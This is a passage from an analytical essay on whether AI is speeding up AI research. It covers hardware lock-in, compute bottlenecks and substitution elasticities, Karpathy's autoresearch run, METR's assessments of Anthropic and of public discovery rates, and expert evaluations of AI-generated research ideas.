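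Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, describe how the problem maintains itself. Chips work best with large, finely tuned kernels, so compilers rely on them, and programming frameworks encourage researchers to build models from the operations those kernels provide. Engineers then tune the same kernels further to improve benchmarks that are already five years old. One of their examples is the capsule network, an alternative design for image recognition whose unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other specialised chips.

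A gain in algorithmic efficiency may have no practical value if the hardware runs the new method slowly. Suppose a new architecture needs half as many operations as the standard one, but the chip performs them at a tenth of its usual speed. Training would take five times as long despite the doubled algorithmic efficiency, so most teams would drop the idea. Something like this happened with unstructured pruning, which removes individual parameters from a network. Hooker describes it as very successful at shrinking models but incompatible with the hardware of the time.

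Hooker expected chip designers to solve that problem because pruning already had wide support. An idea without that support has worse prospects, since a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for Transformers could hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of producing it word by word.

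It is hard to know how much the field has lost this way because, as Hooker acknowledges, there is little data on whether a losing idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, may simply be a worse idea. Neural networks are better evidence that hardware can hold back a good idea, because they succeeded once the hardware changed.

### Whether coding agents loosen the hold of existing tools

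If a coding agent could write a fast kernel in an afternoon, researchers could test unusual ideas fairly, and Barham and Isard's complaint would be much weaker. Unlike FlexAttention, which covers only ideas that fit its template, a coding agent could in principle write a kernel for any idea.

But agents have learned from existing code, most of which uses the popular frameworks for conventional models. Reinforcement learning may strengthen their tendency to write conventional code. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), small language models played puzzles in which a familiar tool usually worked but an unfamiliar one was occasionally needed. When the models had rarely seen the unfamiliar choice, reinforcement learning cut the already small probability they gave it by a quarter to a half. A coding agent trained on tests that conventional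 code usually passes could also become less likely to try alternatives, although the puzzles are very different from kernel programming.

Agents could also make every idea faster to implement and still shift research towards familiar ones. Suppose an engineer needs one day to implement a standard variant and 20 days for an unusual design, while an agent needs one hour for the standard variant and 50 hours for the unusual design. With eight-hour days, the unusual design takes the agent less than a third of the engineer's time, but choosing it now means giving up 50 standard experiments instead of 20. A laboratory with a fixed budget might reasonably run fewer unusual experiments than before.

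Researchers could measure this by giving agents and engineers the same conventional and unconventional tasks and recording the cost of reaching a given speed on the chip. If the ratio of unconventional to conventional cost is lower for agents, they reduce the advantage that existing tools give conventional designs. I would guess the result depends on supervision, since someone has to ask for the unusual design.

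### Newly possible or newly affordable

In Weitzman's terms, an experiment that takes fewer resources eases the processing limit, while a new direction adds seed ideas. The puzzle experiments show how easily people can mistake one for the other. When the unfamiliar choice appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training data, no run learned it on the standard budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four or eight times the budget. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict whether a run would learn it by counting the groups of attempts in which the unfamiliar choice would win at least once. A run had a 10% chance of learning it with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80.

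These thresholds apply to small models in one artificial world, but the same arithmetic is useful for DeepSeek's run, which contained about 333,000 groups. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, about 530 of those groups would have included a success, so the run might have started slowly and still worked. At one in a trillion, the run would have had to be about 7 million times as long to expect 35 groups with a success. More money would have been enough in the first case, but the second would have required a better starting point. Karpathy's early web agent was probably closer to the second case.

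The base model seems to have been able to do much of what reinforcement learning adds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 maths problems that a model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, a human check confirmed ten new steps, nine of which also appeared in the base model's attempts.

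Bansal and colleagues found a broader effect when they applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model: the chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts also rose. This doesn't establish that the solutions were new. If the success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of solving it within 32 attempts rises from 28% to 81%, even though the model could already solve it. Even if a model fails every attempt, however many it makes, its chance of success could be very small rather than zero.

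A better test would mix old and new models, compute and tools. Researchers could give an old model today's compute and software, and limit a current model to the old compute and tools. If the old model succeeds after enough attempts, the research direction had only needed more compute. If it keeps failing, they could give it the start of a successful solution and see how much of it the model needs to finish.

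A pretrained model is itself a product of compute, which complicates the comparison. DeepSeek's base model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to pretrain, and anyone who downloads it can run experiments that depend on that work without repeating it. An experiment can therefore appear to need little compute because someone else has already done most of the computation.

Web agents, neural networks and training on another model's output all have clear predecessors in older papers, which suggests that progress more often revives proposals than creates them. To test this fairly, researchers could list the proposals that people published by 2015 and then abandoned, and try a random sample of them with current models. They would also need to search the older literature for predecessors of today's most productive research topics. Topics with no recognisable predecessor would be the best candidates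 for directions that did not exist before.

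## Whether experiment compute is the limit on testing ideas

A new or revived idea in machine learning usually needs a training run before anyone knows whether it works. In Weitzman's terms, the run is the cost of developing a seed idea, and experiment compute sets the processing limit. A laboratory with a million AI researchers might have far more ideas than it could test, and more researchers would then achieve little. But better algorithms also reduce the compute that training needs, so algorithmic progress might itself raise the limit.

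### Two cases with hardware fixed

Suppose a laboratory has K operations of experiment compute a year and can't buy more chips. Let T be the number of ideas it has tested so far, and assume that algorithmic efficiency rises in proportion:

A = a·T.

If researchers can learn what they need by training models to a fixed level of performance, better algorithms make every test cheaper. A run that took s operations when A was 1 now takes s/A, so

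tests per year = K ÷ (s/A) = (K/s)·A = (aK/s)·T.

The number of new tests is a constant fraction of those already done. Tested ideas and efficiency both grow exponentially.

But perhaps researchers can trust a result only if the run uses at least a fraction f of the compute in the laboratory's largest training run. With the same chips, the largest run still takes M operations, however good the algorithms are. It just produces a better model. Then

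tests per year = K ÷ (f·M),

which never changes, so efficiency grows only linearly.

The table follows a laboratory that has already tested 1,000 ideas and can test 100 in the coming year.

| Year | A if tests get cheaper | Tests that year | A if tests stay near frontier scale | Tests that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 259 | 2 | 100 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 673 | 3 | 100 |
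| 30 | 17.4 | 1,745 | 4 | 100 |

Both results depend on A being proportional to T, which means r is 1. If doubling A takes four times as many tests, r is 0.5, and A after 20 years is about 2 with cheaper tests and 1.7 without them. Growth is then roughly linear even with cheaper tests. If r is 2, A explodes within 15 years when tests get cheaper, but only quadruples in ten years when they don't.

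### How laboratories divide their compute

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research and development compute went to the final runs that produced released models. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese and disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
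| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

With its remaining $4.5 billion, some of which went on synthetic data, OpenAI could have repeated all its final runs about nine times, or run about 900 experiments that each cost 1% as much as those runs combined. If OpenAI could test ideas only at that scale, it could have tested hundreds in the year, not millions. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

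These budgets show that companies value experiments highly, but not that they are short of compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more direct evidence. In August 2026, the company restricted where staff could run its Astra model after signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, reinforcement learning on Astra-class models used 59% fewer chips, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though perhaps less valuable ones. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

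Compute isn't the only constraint. Human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

Real laboratories also keep buying chips. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some of that compute goes to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for users.

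### Whether researchers can replace compute

A laboratory short of chips could hire people to design its experiments more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ here (unrelated to the σ in Tsur and Zemel's model). Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 1, the laboratory uses twice as much compute per researcher and divides its budget as before. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 0, compute per researcher doesn't change, as when a taxi firm needs one driver for every car.

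The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case no amount of one can make up for a fixed supply of the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calculates how fast research could go with unlimited labour and today's compute, assuming that both inputs matter equally at the start. The table adds two intermediate steps.

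| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI had cited a σ estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would limit the speedup to about sixfold. Davidson thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, partly because manufacturing has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment. He also argues that values in this range give similar speedups until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to understate the difference, since the table already shows a threefold gap when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

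### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs,

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ·log(wage ÷ price of compute).

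Fitting this equation gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

E = x·(research compute ÷ training compute).

Here x is the gain from learning from smaller runs. If researchers can predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

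The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages. If compute halves in price while the largest run grows eightfold, an experiment at 1% of that scale costs four times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. With compute getting cheaper, this is what one would expect if it was replacing labour. But if the relevant price is that of a near-frontier experiment, which rose, the growing share suggests that companies can't do without such experiments.

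With chips fixed and AI systems able to replace human researchers, Whitfill and Wu's conditions for self-sustaining acceleration are, in the notation used so far:

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that even a fixed human team would keep speeding up.

An accelerating software feedback loop is therefore plausible if σ is 2.58. If σ is near 0, the loop requires a negative β, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

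The data are too weak to choose between the estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so that equation's very close fit is not much evidence that it is right. If the true ratio differed from a third by a constant factor, the estimate of σ would not change, but if the true ratio drifted over time, the estimate could be badly distorted.

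The first estimate is also less robust than the second. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, while the second stayed near zero. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold in their model. The difference might not matter for a long time, because with equal starting weights, a σ of 0.89 would still allow research to become roughly 300 times as fast.

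The conditions assume that better algorithms provide more AI researchers but no more experiments. If better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, both inputs grow with A. Total research effort then grows with A for any value of σ, and acceleration again requires only that r exceed 1. So whether experiments must grow with frontier models matters more than exactly how well labour replaces compute.

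*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of automated research, cites Whitfill and Wu but leaves the full role of compute to later work.

### What partial substitution implies

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, worked through the case where σ is 1. They estimated that after late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency rose about threefold a year. Judging by OpenAI's budget, compute makes up about two thirds of research effort. Total research input therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96.

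If compute stops growing, more AI researchers can raise only the remaining third of the input. The number that has to exceed 1 then falls from 0.96 to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r by counting published papers. Most of those estimates were above 1, but all of them fall below 1 when divided by three. The division is appropriate only if better algorithms don't reduce the compute that useful experiments need.

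METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives compute less weight:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. Kwa calculates that coding agents have made researchers about 2.8 times as productive, assuming they used to spend half their time coding and the new code is as useful as the old. With the same compute, that would make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a 3.5-fold rise in productivity.

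With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds for compute, the same 2.8-fold productivity gain would speed up research only 1.4 times, and doubling the pace would take an eightfold gain. Kwa prefers a lower estimate of a 2.5-fold gain, since some of the extra code may be padding or barely useful.

### Choosing experiments better and wasting fewer

Davidson's main reply to the bottleneck argument is that able researchers could learn much more from the same chips. For example, a laboratory could test 100 ideas for a tenth of the usual time and complete only the best ten. That would take the compute of 19 full runs instead of 100. The saving depends on early results predicting later ones, and better judgement might improve those predictions.

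Elasticities from manufacturing mostly reflect the effect of adding workers rather than the effect of having better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers cited by Davidson, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. These are guesses from a very small group, but they suggest that much of today's experiment compute goes to tests that a better researcher would skip.

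Agents can also prevent failed runs. OpenAI staff report that coding agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. But these gains are limited. If failed jobs and idle chips waste half of a laboratory's experiment compute, eliminating all the waste can only double the number of useful tests.

It is less clear that agents choose experiments well. *MLS-Bench* (2026) gave five agents a limited compute budget, which they could divide among experiments of different sizes. Their results were generally worse than in the standard version of the test, which gave them less freedom. GPT-5.4 used little compute and was the only one to improve, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and did worse. Stronger models have come out since, so this weakness may be temporary.

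### Whether small runs predict large ones

Testing ideas on small models would save the most compute. A laboratory that tries 100 ideas at 1% of full scale and then tests the five most promising at full scale uses as much compute as six full runs. Even if the small tests miss half of the good ideas, the laboratory finds about eight times as many good ideas per unit of compute as it would by testing all 100 at full scale.

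*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if total computation had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or if hardware had been capped at eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the figure of half counts every innovation equally, and a few methods account for most of the measured gain in efficiency.

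For innovations that needed substantial resources, the amount needed doubled every year. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so these innovations needed a shrinking fraction of frontier compute. This is some evidence that x, the gain from learning from smaller runs, can rise over time.

A fixed x would not be enough for sustained acceleration. If researchers can always learn from runs at 1% of frontier scale, they can do 100 times as many tests as they could at full scale, but that number doesn't grow. For the number of tests to grow with A, the necessary fraction has to keep falling.

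Small runs can also be misleading. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving a model's parameters smaller starting values lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Someone who tested only the small model would have expected far too much, and someone who then tested the larger one might have dropped the idea. The researchers traced the shrinking gain to a small constant in layer normalisation, which hid the effect of the smaller values, and to a tendency for attention to concentrate on the first token. Fixing both problems restored the gain.

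OpenAI's mistaken 2020 advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text shows how much damage such errors can do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work that traced the mistake to details that distort small runs most, such as how to count parameters and how to tune models of different sizes. It also cites evidence that scaling laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

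*Small-Scale Experiments* argues that better technique could fix much of this. Small models are unusually hard to tune, and researchers may need to try hundreds of configurations instead of the handful they try now. But a model a hundredth of the size, trained on a hundredth of the text, takes a ten-thousandth of the compute, so even 300 such runs would use only 3% of the compute of one large run. The paper also observes that pretraining research has become exponentially more expensive, though one might have expected small experiments to keep costs down. Either companies have trouble making small runs work, or large runs provide enough extra information to justify the expense.

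### What the past decade suggests

Davidson also argues from history that near-frontier experiments haven't been essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer of these experiments, yet progress apparently didn't slow down.

A commenter on Davidson's essay replies that individual laboratories could have kept up by raising their budgets. A company that spends 100 times as much on its models can still put half of its training compute into 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of its largest run. Davidson is unsure how the number of near-frontier experiments has changed within laboratories. The recent trend may even have reversed, since Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes available compute as growing relative to the size of training runs.

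Another commenter points out that experiment compute has varied by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become almost useless without more of the other. Davidson finds this a persuasive objection to the simple version of the bottleneck argument. It is less persuasive if the input that matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less than raw compute.

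### Work that needs little compute

Laboratories might also improve AI in ways that take few large experiments, such as writing better software around an existing model or speeding up the programs that run on their chips. Davidson compares these to several routes to the same place. A compute shortage would stop progress only if it blocked every route, and researchers would move to whichever one made the best use of abundant labour.

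That is a good reason to expect the bottleneck to ease somewhat, but approaches that need little compute may also run out of easy improvements sooner. Universities have for years been able to work on training tricks that can be tested on eight chips. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

Experiments would take time even if compute were unlimited. If each result determines what to try next and a run takes a week, a project can take only 52 steps a year, however many chips it has. Philip Trammell argues that standard growth models leave out such limits on dividing and coordinating research. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), he thinks these limits could delay or even prevent a technological singularity.

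### Research agents also use chips

An AI that does research needs compute to design better experiments. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of coding-agent computation a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, those rates come to at least $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher. OpenAI's actual cost is presumably lower.

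Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending has recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI's total compute spending. OpenAI would soon have to move chips from experiments or customers to agents, or agent use would have to grow more slowly.

Suppose that σ is 1, compute has a weight of two thirds, and a laboratory moves a third of its experiment chips to running agents. With the same researchers, and before counting any help from the agents, research would slow by about 24%. The agents would have to make the laboratory's research labour about 2.25 times as productive to make up for this. Agents that took less compute to run would need fewer chips, but if experiments also took less compute, each of those chips could have run more experiments.

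### Trials that could measure the limit

Ho and Whitfill think economists have learned most of what they can from existing data, and they call for experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Another is to test systematically whether methods found in small runs keep their advantage in large ones.

Varying compute alone would show how much it matters, but not whether labour can replace it. To test that, an experimenter could also give some teams more researchers or better agents. If this helped teams with small compute budgets nearly as much as teams with large ones, labour would be a good substitute for compute. If it helped only the teams with large budgets, the bottleneck argument would be much stronger.

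A trial like this could use small models and cost relatively little. But it would not show whether the winning methods work at frontier scale. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that checking this takes a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

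## What AI systems doing research have found so far

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy gave a coding agent the training code for nanochat and left it running for about two days. In this method, which he called autoresearch, the agent edits the code, trains a small model briefly, keeps the edit if the loss falls, and then tries another. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a retelling of Karpathy's posts. The kept changes also improved a model twice as deep. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%, according to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*. On average, the agent made about 35 attempts for each change it kept, and each kept change saved about 0.6%.

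Karpathy thought the improvements were real but did not consider them novel, ground-breaking research. Several corrected his own oversights. For example, his version of QK-norm lacked a multiplier, which left attention spread too evenly over the text. He wrote that without more specific instructions, the agent tends to do something like hyperparameter tuning, which means adjusting the settings of an existing method.

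Some critics thought autoresearch was a rediscovery of AutoML. Fortune (2026) points out that AutoML usually relies on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to choose its next experiment, whereas an agent can read papers and form a hypothesis first. So autoresearch could in principle go well beyond tuning, though it mostly didn't in this run.

The gains were also additive, meaning that each change helped about as much alongside the others as it did alone. This is some evidence against recombinant growth, because if two changes work equally well with or without each other, neither made the other possible.

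### Where public discoveries have sped up

In August 2026 METR studied whether AI had raised the overall rate of discovery. It used agents to collect public records of discoveries in three areas and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. METR audited the data but expects that some mistakes remain.

The sharpest change was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The table compares all of 2025 with part of 2026. cURL transfers data over the internet, and OpenSSL encrypts connections.

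| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026, up to the date shown | Of these, linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

AI accounts for most of the increase in cURL and OpenSSL but little of it in the other two, unless many finders used AI without crediting it. The flaws linked to AI also tend to be less serious. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew by only 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45%.

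Mathematics seems to have accelerated too, though METR found this harder to measure. Monthly submissions of new papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. But paper counts are a poor measure of discovery, so METR also checked lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. By August 2026, AI had helped settle three of them that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which held that polynomial maps of a certain kind always have polynomial inverses. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions.

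METR followed seven long-running measures of efficiency in optimisation and found no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers have credited a language model in only one change to its main version, a 0.6% speedup. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time by about 23%, but earlier records had brought gains of similar size. Progress on the nanoGPT speedrun, where AI systems have contributed a few small records, was too irregular to judge.

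METR finds this puzzling, because a team reported in January 2026 that a simple AI method, run very cheaply, beat the best known result on every optimisation problem it attempted. One possible explanation is that people have spent far more on using AI to look for vulnerabilities. Another is secrecy, since companies have good reason to hide methods that make training cheaper. Anthropic also limited the help that Claude Fable 5 gives with developing frontier language models, so outsiders may have used a weakened tool.

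Another possible explanation comes from the apple-picking model. Old software contains a huge amount of code that nobody has examined carefully, so many of its flaws may be easy to find. Skilled people have been tuning Stockfish for over a decade, so most of the remaining improvements may be too hard for an agent to find.

### Two hard problems in optimisation

Three months after METR's review, on 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (2026), an optimisation researcher, calls the two big open problems in the field. Her post is *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

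The first concerns linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan when costs and limits are proportional to the amounts chosen. A refinery might use it to decide how much of each kind of crude oil to buy. Efficient methods have existed since 1979, but the number of steps they take grows with the number of digits in the data. OpenAI's algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning its number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables and limits, however many digits the data has. The mathematician Stephen Smale included this problem in his 1998 list of problems for the next century, one of the lists METR had used.

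The second result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which bears on linear programming. The permitted plans in a linear program form a many-sided solid with one dimension for each variable, and if there is a best plan, it can usually be found at a corner. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, moves along the edges from corner to corner. According to the conjecture, a reasonably short path along the edges always connects any two corners. OpenAI's proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified, shows that some solids have corners that no such path connects. Therefore, no rule for choosing the next edge can make the simplex method efficient in every case.

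These results don't seem to have been within easy reach, since experts had worked on both problems for decades. The disproof also changes what is worth trying, because researchers can stop looking for a perfect rule for the simplex method.

But people had posed both questions long before, and choosing a question is a large part of opening a new direction. Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis also began with an existing question, a statement about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that a generic prompt can hide expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

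### Checking a proof and checking a training method

A proof checker can confirm a proof without anyone repeating the search that found it, but testing a new training method takes experiments, and their results vary from run to run.

Suppose a researcher is looking for changes that save 0.6% of training time, the average in Karpathy's run, and that random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.5%. If the researcher trains the old and new versions once each, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7%. A change that has no effect will then appear to save 0.6% or more about a fifth of the time, so about 140 out of 700 such changes would look like improvements.

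With 13 runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.2%, and only about one useless change in 700 would pass. But the whole search would need roughly 18,000 runs instead of 1,400. In practice, researchers would run the full test only on changes that looked good at first. Karpathy's later test on a larger model was a check of this kind, and it is the main reason to believe the 11% gain was real.

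Unlike a theorem, even a well-tested improvement in machine learning may disappear at a larger scale. AI's success in mathematics therefore shows that it can have very good ideas, but not that it can affordably pick out the good ones in machine learning. AI probably has the greatest advantage in work on kernels, where a program can check the output and measure the speed within seconds.

### What happens inside the companies

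Public records would not include discoveries that companies keep to themselves. But between August and October 2026, METR staff examined internal test scores, training compute and staffing data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

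The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but does not extend that estimate to late 2025, when other causes probably mattered more.

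Outsiders can't check that 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That would be a good reason to withhold descriptions of new training methods, but outsiders would need those descriptions to judge whether AI had found any.

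Part of the measured acceleration comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The apple-picking model predicts such a jump for a new generation of agents. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule this reading out. They are evidence for a lasting acceleration, but the faster period is only a year long.

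Anthropic's own estimates were similar but more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

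### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each used to contribute one unit and compute still does, algorithms must contribute three units to double the total from two to four, so algorithmic progress must triple. If algorithms instead used to contribute two thirds of the growth, algorithmic progress must rise 2.5-fold to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

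Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling the pace through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range therefore becomes a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the labour boost has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate of the boost needed today is about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about twelvefold.

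The calculation depends heavily on the weight given to compute. If that weight is two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, doubling or tripling algorithmic progress would take 8 to 27 times as much labour, even before allowing for the lost easy improvements. Either compute matters less than Ho and Whitfill thought, AI also makes experiments more efficient, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR supposes.

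In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude finished that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead. An agent that runs a long tuning exercise by itself could count as leading it, so AI-led work isn't necessarily original.

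By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI is automating some components, but people remain involved. The two companies may be in different positions. They may also be measuring different things, because AECI tracks how good the finished models are, while an end-to-end assessment covers the research process.

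### Ideas that look new on paper

A more direct test of originality is to have experts judge AI-generated ideas. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) ran such a test in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, some to write proposals and others to review both these and the AI's proposals without knowing which were which. Reviewers rated the AI's proposals as more novel than the researchers' (about 5.6 versus 4.8 on a ten-point scale) and slightly less feasible.

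When the model produced 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. If that pattern holds, running more copies of one model would add few new ideas, and λ, the gain from parallel effort, would be low even with unlimited compute for experiments.

Some AI-written research proposals probably seemed more novel than they were. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 such proposals. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. A reviewer who doesn't know the earlier paper could easily rate such a proposal as new.

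In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested how well the ideas worked in practice. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either an AI or a person, and each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying it out. When reviewers scored the finished projects, the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, which erased the AI's earlier lead, apparently because a proposal can look good when its flaws haven't been found yet.

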